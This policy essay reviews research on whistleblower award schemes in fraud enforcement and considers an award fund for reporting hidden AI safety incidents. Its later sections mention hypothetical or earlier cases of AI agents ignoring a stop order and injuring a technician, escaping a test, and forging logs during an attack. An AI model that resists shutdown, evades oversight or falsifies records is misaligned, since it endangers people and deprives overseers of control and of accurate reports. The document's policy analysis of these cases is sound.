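The researchers used 5,138 suits filed between 1994 and 2012 to compare the change in each affected region with the change elsewhere. After a ruling, the affected courts received 6.9% more suits, and the Justice Department investigated suits there for 36.5% longer. The share of suits it joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3% (apparently percentage points). If larger awards mainly attracted people with hopeless cases, both shares should have fallen.

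The evidence that bigger awards bring more suits is stronger than the evidence that they bring better ones. After the 1994 ruling, the Justice Department could no longer block a bad settlement in a case it hadn't joined. This gave it a new reason to join cases, so it may have joined more suits even if they were no better than before.

Longer investigations are also ambiguous. Dey and colleagues take them as a sign that whistleblowers had brought something worth investigating, but the investigations may have taken longer because the evidence was thin or complicated. Nguyen found that higher incentives under state false-claims laws made cases longer without changing their overall quality. State agencies also filed fewer civil cases of their own when they had more reason to leave enforcement to whistleblowers, so some private suits may replace public ones.

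To check whether the Justice Department had changed its practices, Dey and colleagues looked at cases it had started without a whistleblower. The effects were significantly smaller in those cases, which supports their interpretation.

They also estimated whether awards make up for what whistleblowers lose. Whistleblowers' incomes were up to 8.6%, or $6,500 a year, below those of similar colleagues, while their expected award was about $140,000. That expected award combines an 18.5% chance of a settlement with an award of about $760,000, so most people who sue get nothing. The income figure is rough because the researchers used the median income of each person's neighbourhood, which would miss a lost salary if the whistleblower didn't move.

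### Medicare's savings

A suit can recover money without preventing future fraud. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) tested whether whistleblowers' suits also changed how hospitals and doctors billed Medicare. He studied the four largest groups of suits that he could match to Medicare's payment records from 1999 to 2016.

| What the whistleblowers alleged | Settlements | What Leder-Luis compared the spending with |
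|---|---|---|
| Hospitals manipulated their costs to claim extra payments meant for very expensive patients | Over $900 million | Other broad kinds of Medicare payment, such as hospice and nursing care |
| The maker of Botox promoted it for unapproved uses and told doctors to miscode the injections | $600 million | Other outpatient procedures |
| Hospitals kept patients in for a spine operation that didn't require a stay | $214 million | Other short hospital stays and other outpatient operations on bones and muscles |
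| Hospitals admitted patients who didn't need to stay | $172 million | Hospitals in states with no defendants |

For each group, he measured what Medicare spent after the first suit and estimated what it would have spent if nobody had sued. He based the estimate on a weighted mixture of other spending that had grown similarly, a method known as synthetic control. Fraudulent billing often grows unusually fast, which made good matches from the same years hard to find, so he also used spending that had grown similarly at other times and shifted the dates to line up.

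In the spine cases, Medicare paid $6,000–11,000 for the operation with a hospital stay and $500–2,000 without one. Some patients would still have had the operation as outpatients, so Leder-Luis subtracted any rise in outpatient spending from the saving on hospital stays.

He estimates that the four groups of suits saved Medicare $18.9 billion in five years, compared with $1.9 billion in settlements. The federal government spent less than $108.5 million on pursuing such cases in 2018. He thinks his estimate of the savings is low, because the suits may also have deterred companies from other kinds of fraud.

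The figure warrants caution. The four groups account for only about 7% of the money from health-care whistleblower settlements, and he chose them for their size. Only 35.7% of all the health-care suits in his data recovered any money.

He also attributes the whole difference in spending to the suits. In the largest group, the extra payments were about $500 million a month when a whistleblower sued, then fell by more than half. But the formula that hospitals exploited applied only before 2004, so new rules may explain part of the fall. After the Botox settlement, the FDA approved the drug for migraines, which suggests that some of the spending the suits prevented would have helped patients.

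Finally, he measured what these suits achieved under the existing system but did not estimate what would have happened if qui tam had never existed. Government auditors might have found some of the frauds eventually. But even if he overestimated the savings fivefold, the true savings would still be about twice the settlements.

### Fraud in company accounts

The SEC's award scheme is harder to test because it covered all listed companies at almost the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used state laws to find one. Before the SEC's scheme began, 17 states had passed false-claims laws under which an insider could earn an award for exposing fraud at a company whose shares the state's pension fund owned. If awards deter fraud, the SEC's scheme should have reduced it more at companies that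 these laws didn't already cover.

Lee had found this pattern in an earlier dissertation. After the SEC's scheme started in 2011, the probability of accounting fraud fell more among companies that had not been exposed to a state law. Exposure to a state law had reduced the probability by 7%.

Berger and Lee measured fraud indirectly, with a score that predicts misstated accounts from warning signs in a company's financial statements, according to Chicago Booth's *Do whistleblowing laws work?* This avoids relying on the frauds that regulators happen to catch. But managers who know the warning signs might learn to avoid them without becoming more honest.

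Other researchers have reached similar conclusions with different methods. Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021), in *A fresh look at whistleblower rewards*, describe a study by Raleigh of corporate insiders trading their own company's shares. Raleigh examined companies that had lobbied against the SEC's scheme, presumably because they had more to fear from it. After Congress created the scheme, their insiders' purchases became less profitable relative to those of insiders at other companies, which suggests less illegal trading. Another study found that a tax whistleblower program in Israel had a deterrent effect. Each study design has its own weakness, but they are unlikely to all err in the same direction by chance.

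### Can money displace conscience?

A nurse who would report a fraud because it's wrong may hesitate if a reward would make her colleagues think she did it for the money. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) tested this in a laboratory. Participants learned that a manager had broken the law, which helped the firm and harmed the public, and then decided whether to report it. The researchers varied whether reporting earned a reward and whether participants could expect others to judge them.

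Rewards made people more likely to report and didn't substantially weaken the effect of social approval or disapproval. The prospect of social judgment encouraged people to report when the public could see the harm and discouraged them when it couldn't.

Small payments seem more likely than large ones to discourage reporting. Nyreröd and Spagnolo describe an experiment by Feldman and Lobel in which a $1,000 reward slightly reduced willingness to report, while a $1 million reward increased it. Fiorin's *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* studied employees of Afghanistan's education ministry, who could confidentially report whether their colleagues came to work. Fiorin randomly varied whether reporting an absence earned money and whether employees saw examples of the penalties that absent colleagues might face. Payment could backfire when employees knew their reports might hurt someone. But the rewards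 were as low as $1.30, and a modest penalty for a colleague is very different from a fine on an employer.

Lawmakers can also increase reporting without paying anyone. In another laboratory experiment, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found that rewards, fines for staying silent and even simple commands all made people more likely to report, and that fines worked best. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that "prosocial" rewards, which don't enrich the whistleblower, were no less effective than cash at motivating people to report.

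Laboratory results are a weak guide to what people do when their careers are at stake. Someone who gives up a few euros to punish an imaginary manager may not give up a salary to report a real one. The experiments can help rule out the claim that payment always displaces moral motives, but they are less useful for predicting how many engineers or accountants will report wrongdoing.

### Britain's case against awards

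The Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority sent staff to visit American agencies and seconded one person to the SEC before writing their 2014 note. They reported that none of the agencies had seen a significant increase in the number or quality of reports. No more than a handful of people had received awards under the new law, and the awards did nothing to protect everyone else.

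The regulators also warned that opportunists might pass on rumours and damage innocent people's reputations, or lure someone into a crime in order to report it. They added that a court might doubt a witness who stood to profit from a conviction, and that highly paid bankers could receive millions for disclosing what they arguably had a duty to report anyway.

The objection about duty is partly moral, and no study can settle that part. But the regulators' factual conclusion went beyond their evidence. They said there was "as yet no empirical evidence" that awards produced more or better reports, but concluded that awards "will not encourage whistleblowing". The SEC's scheme was only about two years old when they visited, and cases take years to produce an award, so it was too early to conclude that it had failed. They mentioned qui tam, which had been paying whistleblowers for decades, but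 noted that it covered only fraud against the government.

In June 2018, the National Whistleblower Center (2018), an American advocacy group, wrote to the Bank of England to complain of "significant inconsistencies and misleading information" in the note. Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021), in *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards*, say that even important institutions have made claims about awards that contradict independent research. Nyreröd and Spagnolo favour awards and the Center campaigns for them, but the main American studies published since 2014 mostly support these critics on this point. Britain's tax authority now pays large awards.

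### False tips

Award schemes attract weak cases, since nearly two-thirds of the health-care suits in Leder-Luis's data recovered nothing. But a suit can fail because the evidence is weak, even if the whistleblower is honest and right. Nyreröd and Spagnolo found little to no evidence that people often fabricate claims, though they cite the National Whistleblower Center for this.

Agencies also need to know whether the good tips are worth the cost of sorting through the bad ones. Nyreröd and Spagnolo estimate that the average tip to the SEC brings in about $60,500 in sanctions and costs about $2,300 to process. They call this a very rough calculation. They seem to assume that the SEC would have missed those cases without a tip, and they leave out what innocent companies spend on lawyers.

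Court-based schemes may screen out poor tips better than agency schemes. Casey and Niblett explore this idea with a theoretical model in *Noise Reduction*. One likely reason is that anyone can email a rumour to an agency, but a qui tam whistleblower needs a lawyer, and a lawyer who is paid only if the case succeeds has good reason to turn down a hopeless one.

### Going over the company's head

Companies complain that awards tempt employees to bypass internal channels. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) suggests capping awards at 10% for whistleblowers who sue without using those channels first. The institute belongs to the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members would pay less if Congress adopted the cap, but the concern is reasonable because a manager can often fix a problem faster than a court.

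*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies whose staff used the internal reporting system more actively faced fewer lawsuits, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. Good management may both encourage internal reports and prevent lawsuits, so the system itself may not explain the whole difference. The study also doesn't test whether awards draw reports away from internal systems.

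Dey and colleagues tested whether larger awards make employees less likely to tell their company first. After the three court rulings raised the likely awards, the share of employee whistleblowers who had done so didn't fall significantly. Their estimate makes a drop of more than about 1.5 percentage points unlikely.

But two opposite changes might have cancelled out. Larger awards could lead one accountant to sue without telling her boss, and another, whose boss had ignored her, to sue instead of giving up. The share would stay the same, but the first accountant's company would lose its chance to fix the problem.

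Researchers disagree about how many whistleblowers tell their company first. Nyreröd and Spagnolo cite figures of 83% for the SEC's scheme and 90% for a sample of 126 qui tam cases. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, an earlier draft of the 2021 study, put the share at 50%. The final version counted only people whose court papers clearly said they had told their company, so the true share is probably higher. Those who did tell their company said it ignored the problem in 60% of cases and opened an investigation in 6%. These figures rely on the whistleblowers' accounts, and companies that fixed the problem quickly are probably missing because nobody sued them.

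### Does it pay to wait?

In Leder-Luis's model, a whistleblower and her lawyer sue over fraud if *p* × *s* × *R* is greater than *C*, where *p* is their chance of winning, *R* is the amount the government would recover, *s* is their share of it, and *C* is the cost of suing, including damage to her career. Because *R* grows with the harm already done, she has a financial reason to let the fraud continue.

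Suppose a fraud costs the government $1 million a month, the company must repay three times the loss, and the whistleblower receives 20%. If she sues after a year, she could receive $7.2 million. If she waits another year, she could receive $14.4 million, but she gets nothing if a colleague sues first. On these numbers alone, waiting gives her the higher expected award if she thinks the chance of a colleague suing during that year is below 50%. She therefore has less reason to wait when many colleagues could discover the fraud than when only she has seen the accounts.

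Nyreröd and Spagnolo argue that waiting isn't a serious problem, mainly because of this race and because the SEC cuts awards for unreasonable delay. They add that without awards some people would never report. Both points are sensible, but neither shows how long whistleblowers wait.

The model also shows the opposite problem, that someone who stops a fraud in its first month earns very little, even if the fraud would have continued for ten years. Leder-Luis suggests that the government could also pay whistleblowers a share of the losses they prevent. The government would then have to estimate those losses in each case, which would be hard even for Medicare, which has detailed records.

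### From fraud to safety

Medicare fraud is unusually easy to study because each false claim has a date, a price and a billing code, and a researcher can compare spending before and after a suit. This research comes closest to a safety result in the suits over spine operations, although those whistleblowers were complaining about overcharging. Leder-Luis found no evidence that the suits harmed patients, and an earlier draft had reported that the resulting changes in care modestly improved their health.

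It is harder to measure whether awards prevent disasters. Suppose an industry has one disaster every 20 years on average, and an award scheme halves the risk. If disasters happen at random, the chance of 20 years without one rises from about 37% to about 61%. Going 20 years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the scheme had worked. Researchers could count near misses instead, but an effective scheme would probably lead people to report more of them.

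A safety whistleblower may also have less evidence to give an investigator. A nurse reporting fraud can produce 400 bills for scans that never took place, while an engineer may have only a test result and her own judgement that a part will fail, and other engineers may honestly disagree. If nobody has been hurt yet, the public can't see the harm. In Butler, Serra and Spagnolo's experiment, the prospect of being judged by others made participants less willing to report when the public couldn't see the harm.

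The British regulators also reported that fewer than 1% of the whistleblowing cases they handled led to fines, and that most reports led to closer supervision instead. This matters more for safety than for fraud, because safety regulators may well respond to a useful report by ordering a repair or an inspection instead of a fine. Under a scheme that pays only from fines, those whistleblowers would go unpaid, like the engineer who reported the steering joint within a week.

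## Could an award scheme work for AI safety?

No law in the United States or the EU seems to offer awards for reporting that an AI company has broken a safety rule, and no known bill before Congress would do so. The closest proposals would reward reports of privacy violations and smuggled computer chips. Copying them into state AI laws wouldn't achieve much, because the fines are so small that a share of them would be little reward. Fixed payments for exposing incidents that a company failed to report look more promising, but they would need a wider definition of an incident than the states now use.

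### What an AI insider can claim today

Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act protects whistleblowers' jobs but offers no award. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Campaigners for AI whistleblowers haven't made awards a priority either. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, makes recommendations in seven areas, but awards aren't among them. Ganz and Koch would like fines for retaliation to go to the person who suffered it, but that would compensate people for the retaliation, not reward them for what they reported.

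An employee can already earn an award if the safety problem is also a fraud. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* (Luskin, 2025) notes that the SEC, the tax authority and several other federal agencies run award schemes. If an AI company tells investors that its model passed a safety test when it failed, an engineer could send the SEC a tip.

She might also have a case if the company sells to the government. The Justice Department's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative aims to make defence contractors follow required information-security standards, according to the National Law Review's *The Future of Privacy Enforcement* (2026). An AI company that falsely claimed to meet those standards could face a False Claims Act suit, and its weak security might let thieves steal its model's weights. But if the company had no government contract, the same weakness wouldn't support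 such a suit.

Whistleblowers may also gain a route through the Federal Trade Commission. A bill introduced on 9 October would protect people who report breaches of consumer protection and antitrust law to the commission and give them incentives to report, according to the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). A company might break consumer law by misleading its customers about safety, but it might not if it released a dangerous model and was honest about the danger.

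### The privacy bill

In February 2026, California Assembly member Pilar Schiavo introduced AB 2021, which would pay people for reporting breaches of the state's consumer privacy law. CalPrivacy (2026), the agency that enforces that law, sponsored the bill. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2021* (2026), a whistleblower would receive 15–33% of the fines, after 5% had gone to privacy grants. She would need a lawyer and could report anonymously through that lawyer. CalPrivacy would decide whether to bring a case. When it set her percentage, it could consider any "unique hardships" she had suffered, so an engineer who lost her job might get a larger share.

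The fines are at most $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional or the company knows that it involves a child under 16. One bad practice can produce thousands of violations. If the agency counted each of 10,000 affected customers as a separate violation, it could fine a company $25 million, and the whistleblower would receive about $3.6–7.8 million. But an AI company that hides one incident has probably committed only one violation.

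The bill, which would create an award for privacy whistleblowers, draws on the work of the group that wrote the California Report on frontier AI, according to Mondaq's *CalPrivacy Supports Bill Providing First-Of-Its-Kind Incentives And Protections For Privacy Whistleblowers*. SB 53, the AI law based on the same report, has no such award.

AB 2021 doesn't seem to have become law. The Assembly referred it to two committees on 2 March, and the public record listed no further action as of June. The two-year session has since ended, so Schiavo would probably have to introduce a new bill.

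### The chip-smuggling bill

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act has got further, passing the Senate unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). It would pay 10–30% of collected fines to people who report illegal exports, including the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, would have to set up a secure reporting platform, formally investigate credible reports within 60 days and update whistleblowers every 30 days. The fines would also cover the program's running costs, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*.

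Awards suit chip smuggling well because the fines could be large and the evidence can be simple. Rounds' office cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks that have each handled transactions worth more than $100 million. If the bureau collected a $100 million fine from one of them, the whistleblower would get $10–30 million. A shipping record may be enough to show that the chips went to a forbidden buyer.

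Insiders could also speed up detection. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes how the chipmaker TSMC learned of a violation from an outside research firm, TechInsights. By the time TSMC told the American authorities, millions of chips had gone to China.

The House still has to pass the bill. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills to the defence package, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The whistleblower bill isn't among them and will lapse in January if the House doesn't act.

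### A share of a small fine

California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. A whistleblower who received the SEC's usual 10–30% of that maximum would get $100,000–300,000. If California also copied the SEC's rule that sanctions must exceed $1 million, she would get nothing for exposing a single violation, because the maximum fine would equal the threshold but not exceed it.

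The table applies the same percentages to other AI laws. None of them actually pays an award.

| Violation | Maximum fine | 10–30% share | Share if the fine must exceed $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: one violation | $1 million | $100,000–300,000 | Nothing |
| New York and Illinois: a later violation | $3 million | $300,000–900,000 | $300,000–900,000 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version: a report ten days late | $10 million | $1–3 million | $1–3 million |
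| EU: 3% of turnover, for a company with $20 billion | $600 million | $60–180 million | $60–180 million |

The largest award California could pay for one violation is $300,000. Daniel Kokotajlo put more than six times that at risk at OpenAI, where he held nearly $2 million of equity. The median Anthropic engineer earns $300,000 in a little over six months.

Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million by reporting, a loss like Kokotajlo's. Her lawyer would take a third of any award, and she thinks she has an even chance of getting one. If the award is 30% of the fine, she would keep 20% of the fine after paying the lawyer, so she can expect 10% on average. The fine would have to exceed $20 million for reporting to make financial sense. That equals 20 maximum fines in California, or the fine for a report 20 days late under the FRONTIER Act.

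Many people would report for a smaller award, because they care about the danger or expect to recover some of their losses through a retaliation claim. But a scheme that attracts only people who would have reported anyway isn't worth much to the state.

Small fines also make it harder for whistleblowers to find a lawyer. A lawyer who takes a third of a $300,000 award earns $100,000, perhaps years later and only if the case succeeds. AB 2021 lets the agency charge the company separately for the whistleblower's reasonable legal fees, and an AI scheme could do the same.

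Large fines create the opposite problem. Under the FRONTIER Act's daily fines, each day a company kept quiet could add $100,000–300,000 to an award, so an insider would have a reason to wait. The authority could reduce awards for insiders who delay, as the SEC does, and could also cap them. A $5 million cap would be more than Kokotajlo had at stake but less than 1% of the EU's $600 million fine.

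### Reports that never lead to a fine

A larger fine wouldn't help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, and it might not help someone who prevents a disaster. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who identified the risk before the Hugging Face attack and warned the government. They think it's unclear whether the law would have protected her job. A percentage scheme probably wouldn't have paid her, because if OpenAI had acted on the warning, there would have been no attack and perhaps nothing to fine.

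Even when a company may have broken the law, proving it can require difficult technical judgement, for instance about whether a model's deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Companies already pay outsiders to report security flaws in their software. OpenAI pays up to $172,000 for a report, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), with more for serious flaws and high-quality reports. A reliable demonstration helps because it shows OpenAI's engineers when someone can exploit the flaw and what damage it does. An award scheme for AI safety could similarly publish levels of severity and pay a bonus for evidence that an investigator can check. But OpenAI can test a flaw by trying to exploit it, while an official may find it much harder to test whether a model was trying to deceive anyone.

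The authority would also need people who can tell a good report from a bad one. According to Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Whistleblowers Would Get Awards Under California Bill* (2026), CalPrivacy already gets about 150 consumer complaints a week without offering awards. It hopes that awards would bring in more technically sophisticated ones. An AI scheme could reduce the volume by limiting awards to current and former staff, contractors and outside testers. Otherwise, officials might have to read many complaints from people about strange chatbot conversations.

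Ganz and Koch say that agencies receiving AI disclosures need technical expertise or ready access to it, and should have the power to act on what they learn. The chip bill may fall short here. It sets a 60-day deadline for opening an investigation, but the deadline doesn't provide investigators, and the bureau's ability to enforce export controls is already "seriously lacking", according to IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a think tank brief that otherwise argues for the bill.

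### Fixed awards from a fund

The government could pay whistleblowers a fixed sum instead of a share of a fine. In October 2026, the Justice Department started a three-year pilot that pays $10,000–30,000 for tips that lead to criminal charges for certain types of health care and government benefits fraud. The department can pay once the charges are public, without waiting for a conviction or a fine. The Treasury has committed $25 million to the pilot, and whistleblowers may still qualify for larger awards under other schemes. Crowell & Moring's *New Developments In DOJ Whistleblower Policies And HHS Disclosures* (2026) describes these terms.

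The pilot still applies only when there is someone to charge with a crime, so it wouldn't cover a launch that is dangerous but legal. Its payments are also too small for frontier AI staff, since $30,000 is about three weeks' pay for the median Anthropic engineer. But it shows that a government can promise an award before it collects anything from the company.

An award of $1 million might be reasonable for exposing a grave AI incident that a company had hidden. Five such awards a year would cost $5 million. If ten large frontier developers split the cost equally, each would pay $500,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company above the $500 million threshold.

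The same fund could pay smaller amounts for warnings that led a company to fix a danger, much as South Korea can reward useful reports that bring in no money. These payments would be harder to administer. If engineers disagreed about whether a model was too dangerous to release, the fund would have to decide who was right or risk paying for an opinion. It could pay only for verifiable results, such as a flaw the company repaired because of the warning. Very small payments might discourage reports, as the laboratory experiment with a $1,000 reward suggests.

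Another problem is that the Justice Department can refuse any payment under its pilot, even for a tip that led to charges. Someone about to risk $2 million of equity will want a firmer promise, so an AI scheme should state its conditions in advance and require payment when a whistleblower meets them.

### Paying for a missed deadline

The simplest condition for an award is that the developer missed a reporting deadline. A whistleblower would have to show that a reportable incident happened, that the developer knew enough for the reporting period to begin, and that it didn't report the incident in time. The authority can check its own files to see whether a report arrived. Nobody has to prove that the model would have caused a catastrophe, or that the mistake behind the incident was illegal.

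In the earlier example, an AI agent ignored an order to stop and burned a technician in a heating network. Selling a faulty agent may be legal, but New York would require a report within 72 hours. If the developer sent nothing, an engineer could give the state a message, dated the first morning, in which her managers discussed both the ignored order and the injury. The state would then have good evidence of a violation and could pay her $1 million from the fund, even though the fine for a first violation couldn't exceed that amount.

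The developer could prevent the award by reporting on time. A manager who knew that any of 30 colleagues could earn $1 million by exposing a hidden incident would have a strong reason to file the report.

The scheme shouldn't tempt those colleagues to keep quiet until the deadline passes. This could be a problem if a court decided that any employee's knowledge starts the reporting period, since an engineer could then create the violation by telling nobody. To qualify for an award, she should have to tell someone responsible before the deadline, unless that person already knew or she reasonably feared retaliation.

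Safety evaluators should be able to claim awards, because they will often be the only people who understand what happened. The SEC excludes most compliance staff, but AB 2021 does not list them among its exclusions. The National Law Review article warned that people whose own job was compliance could therefore seek awards. An AI scheme could address that concern by excluding only the person who was supposed to file the report, unless a superior overruled her.

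All of this depends on how the law defines an incident, because a company can't miss the deadline for a report it wasn't required to make. The next table compares the state laws with two federal bills. The last column covers Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, whose list of reportable events appears in the Gladewater Mirror.

| What the company kept quiet about | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | AI Incident Reporting Act |
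|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copied a model's weights, but nobody was hurt | No violation | Violation | Violation |
| An agent escaped from a test without hurting or deceiving anyone | No violation | Violation, if this is a loss of control | Probably a violation, as an attempt to evade human oversight |
| A test showed that a model could help attack critical infrastructure | No violation | Probably no violation | Violation |
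| An agent ignored an order to stop and burned a technician | Violation | Violation | Probably a violation, as resistance to shutdown |

An award for missed deadlines under the state laws would pay an insider only in the last of these four cases, after someone had been hurt. The engineer who revealed the theft of the weights would get nothing, though her report might be the most useful. Moran's bill would allow awards in all four cases, but people would argue about what some of its terms mean. For example, an agent that carries on for two seconds after an order to stop might be resisting shutdown or just finishing a calculation.

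The Hugging Face attack is a doubtful case that falls between these. To win an award for revealing the agents' forged logs, an OpenAI engineer would have had to persuade Cal OES that it had been wrong to say the attack didn't meet the threshold. It would be fairer for an independent panel to decide such claims.

### Keeping dangerous details secret

AB 2021 requires a whistleblower to hand over "substantially all material evidence and information" she has. This makes sense for privacy violations, but an AI engineer could read a similar rule as an instruction to copy a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. The prospect of $1 million would make her more likely to take too much.

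An AI scheme could require less information at first. The engineer would say what happened, when, who knew and where the company keeps the logs, and investigators would then demand the technical records from the company. But the company may delete the records or resist handing them over, as California accuses OpenAI of doing. The law could therefore let the engineer keep copies of the logs and messages that prove the incident, but not of model weights or instructions for an attack.

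She would also need a safe place to send them. The chip bill's secure platform and the EU AI Office's encrypted inbox are reasonable models. An engineer who isn't sure whether she has seen anything reportable can already use Third Opinion, a service run by the AI Whistleblower Initiative. According to Ganz and Koch's guide, she can ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. If engineers did this before reporting, officials might receive fewer weak tips.

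A scheme could also refuse awards to people who publish dangerous technical details. There is precedent for requiring some secrecy, since the False Claims Act already makes whistleblowers file their complaints in secret. But this exclusion should be narrow. If it covered general warnings, the government would be paying people to keep quiet about dangers to the public, much as OpenAI's exit contracts used equity to discourage criticism.

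An authority might also do nothing while the whistleblower waits for her award. Ganz and Koch recommend fixed deadlines for answering reports, like those in the EU's Whistleblower Directive. If the authority missed a deadline, the scheme could let her tell the public that she had reported a danger and received no answer, and still claim the award. She would have to keep the method of attack secret, because publishing it would still be dangerous.
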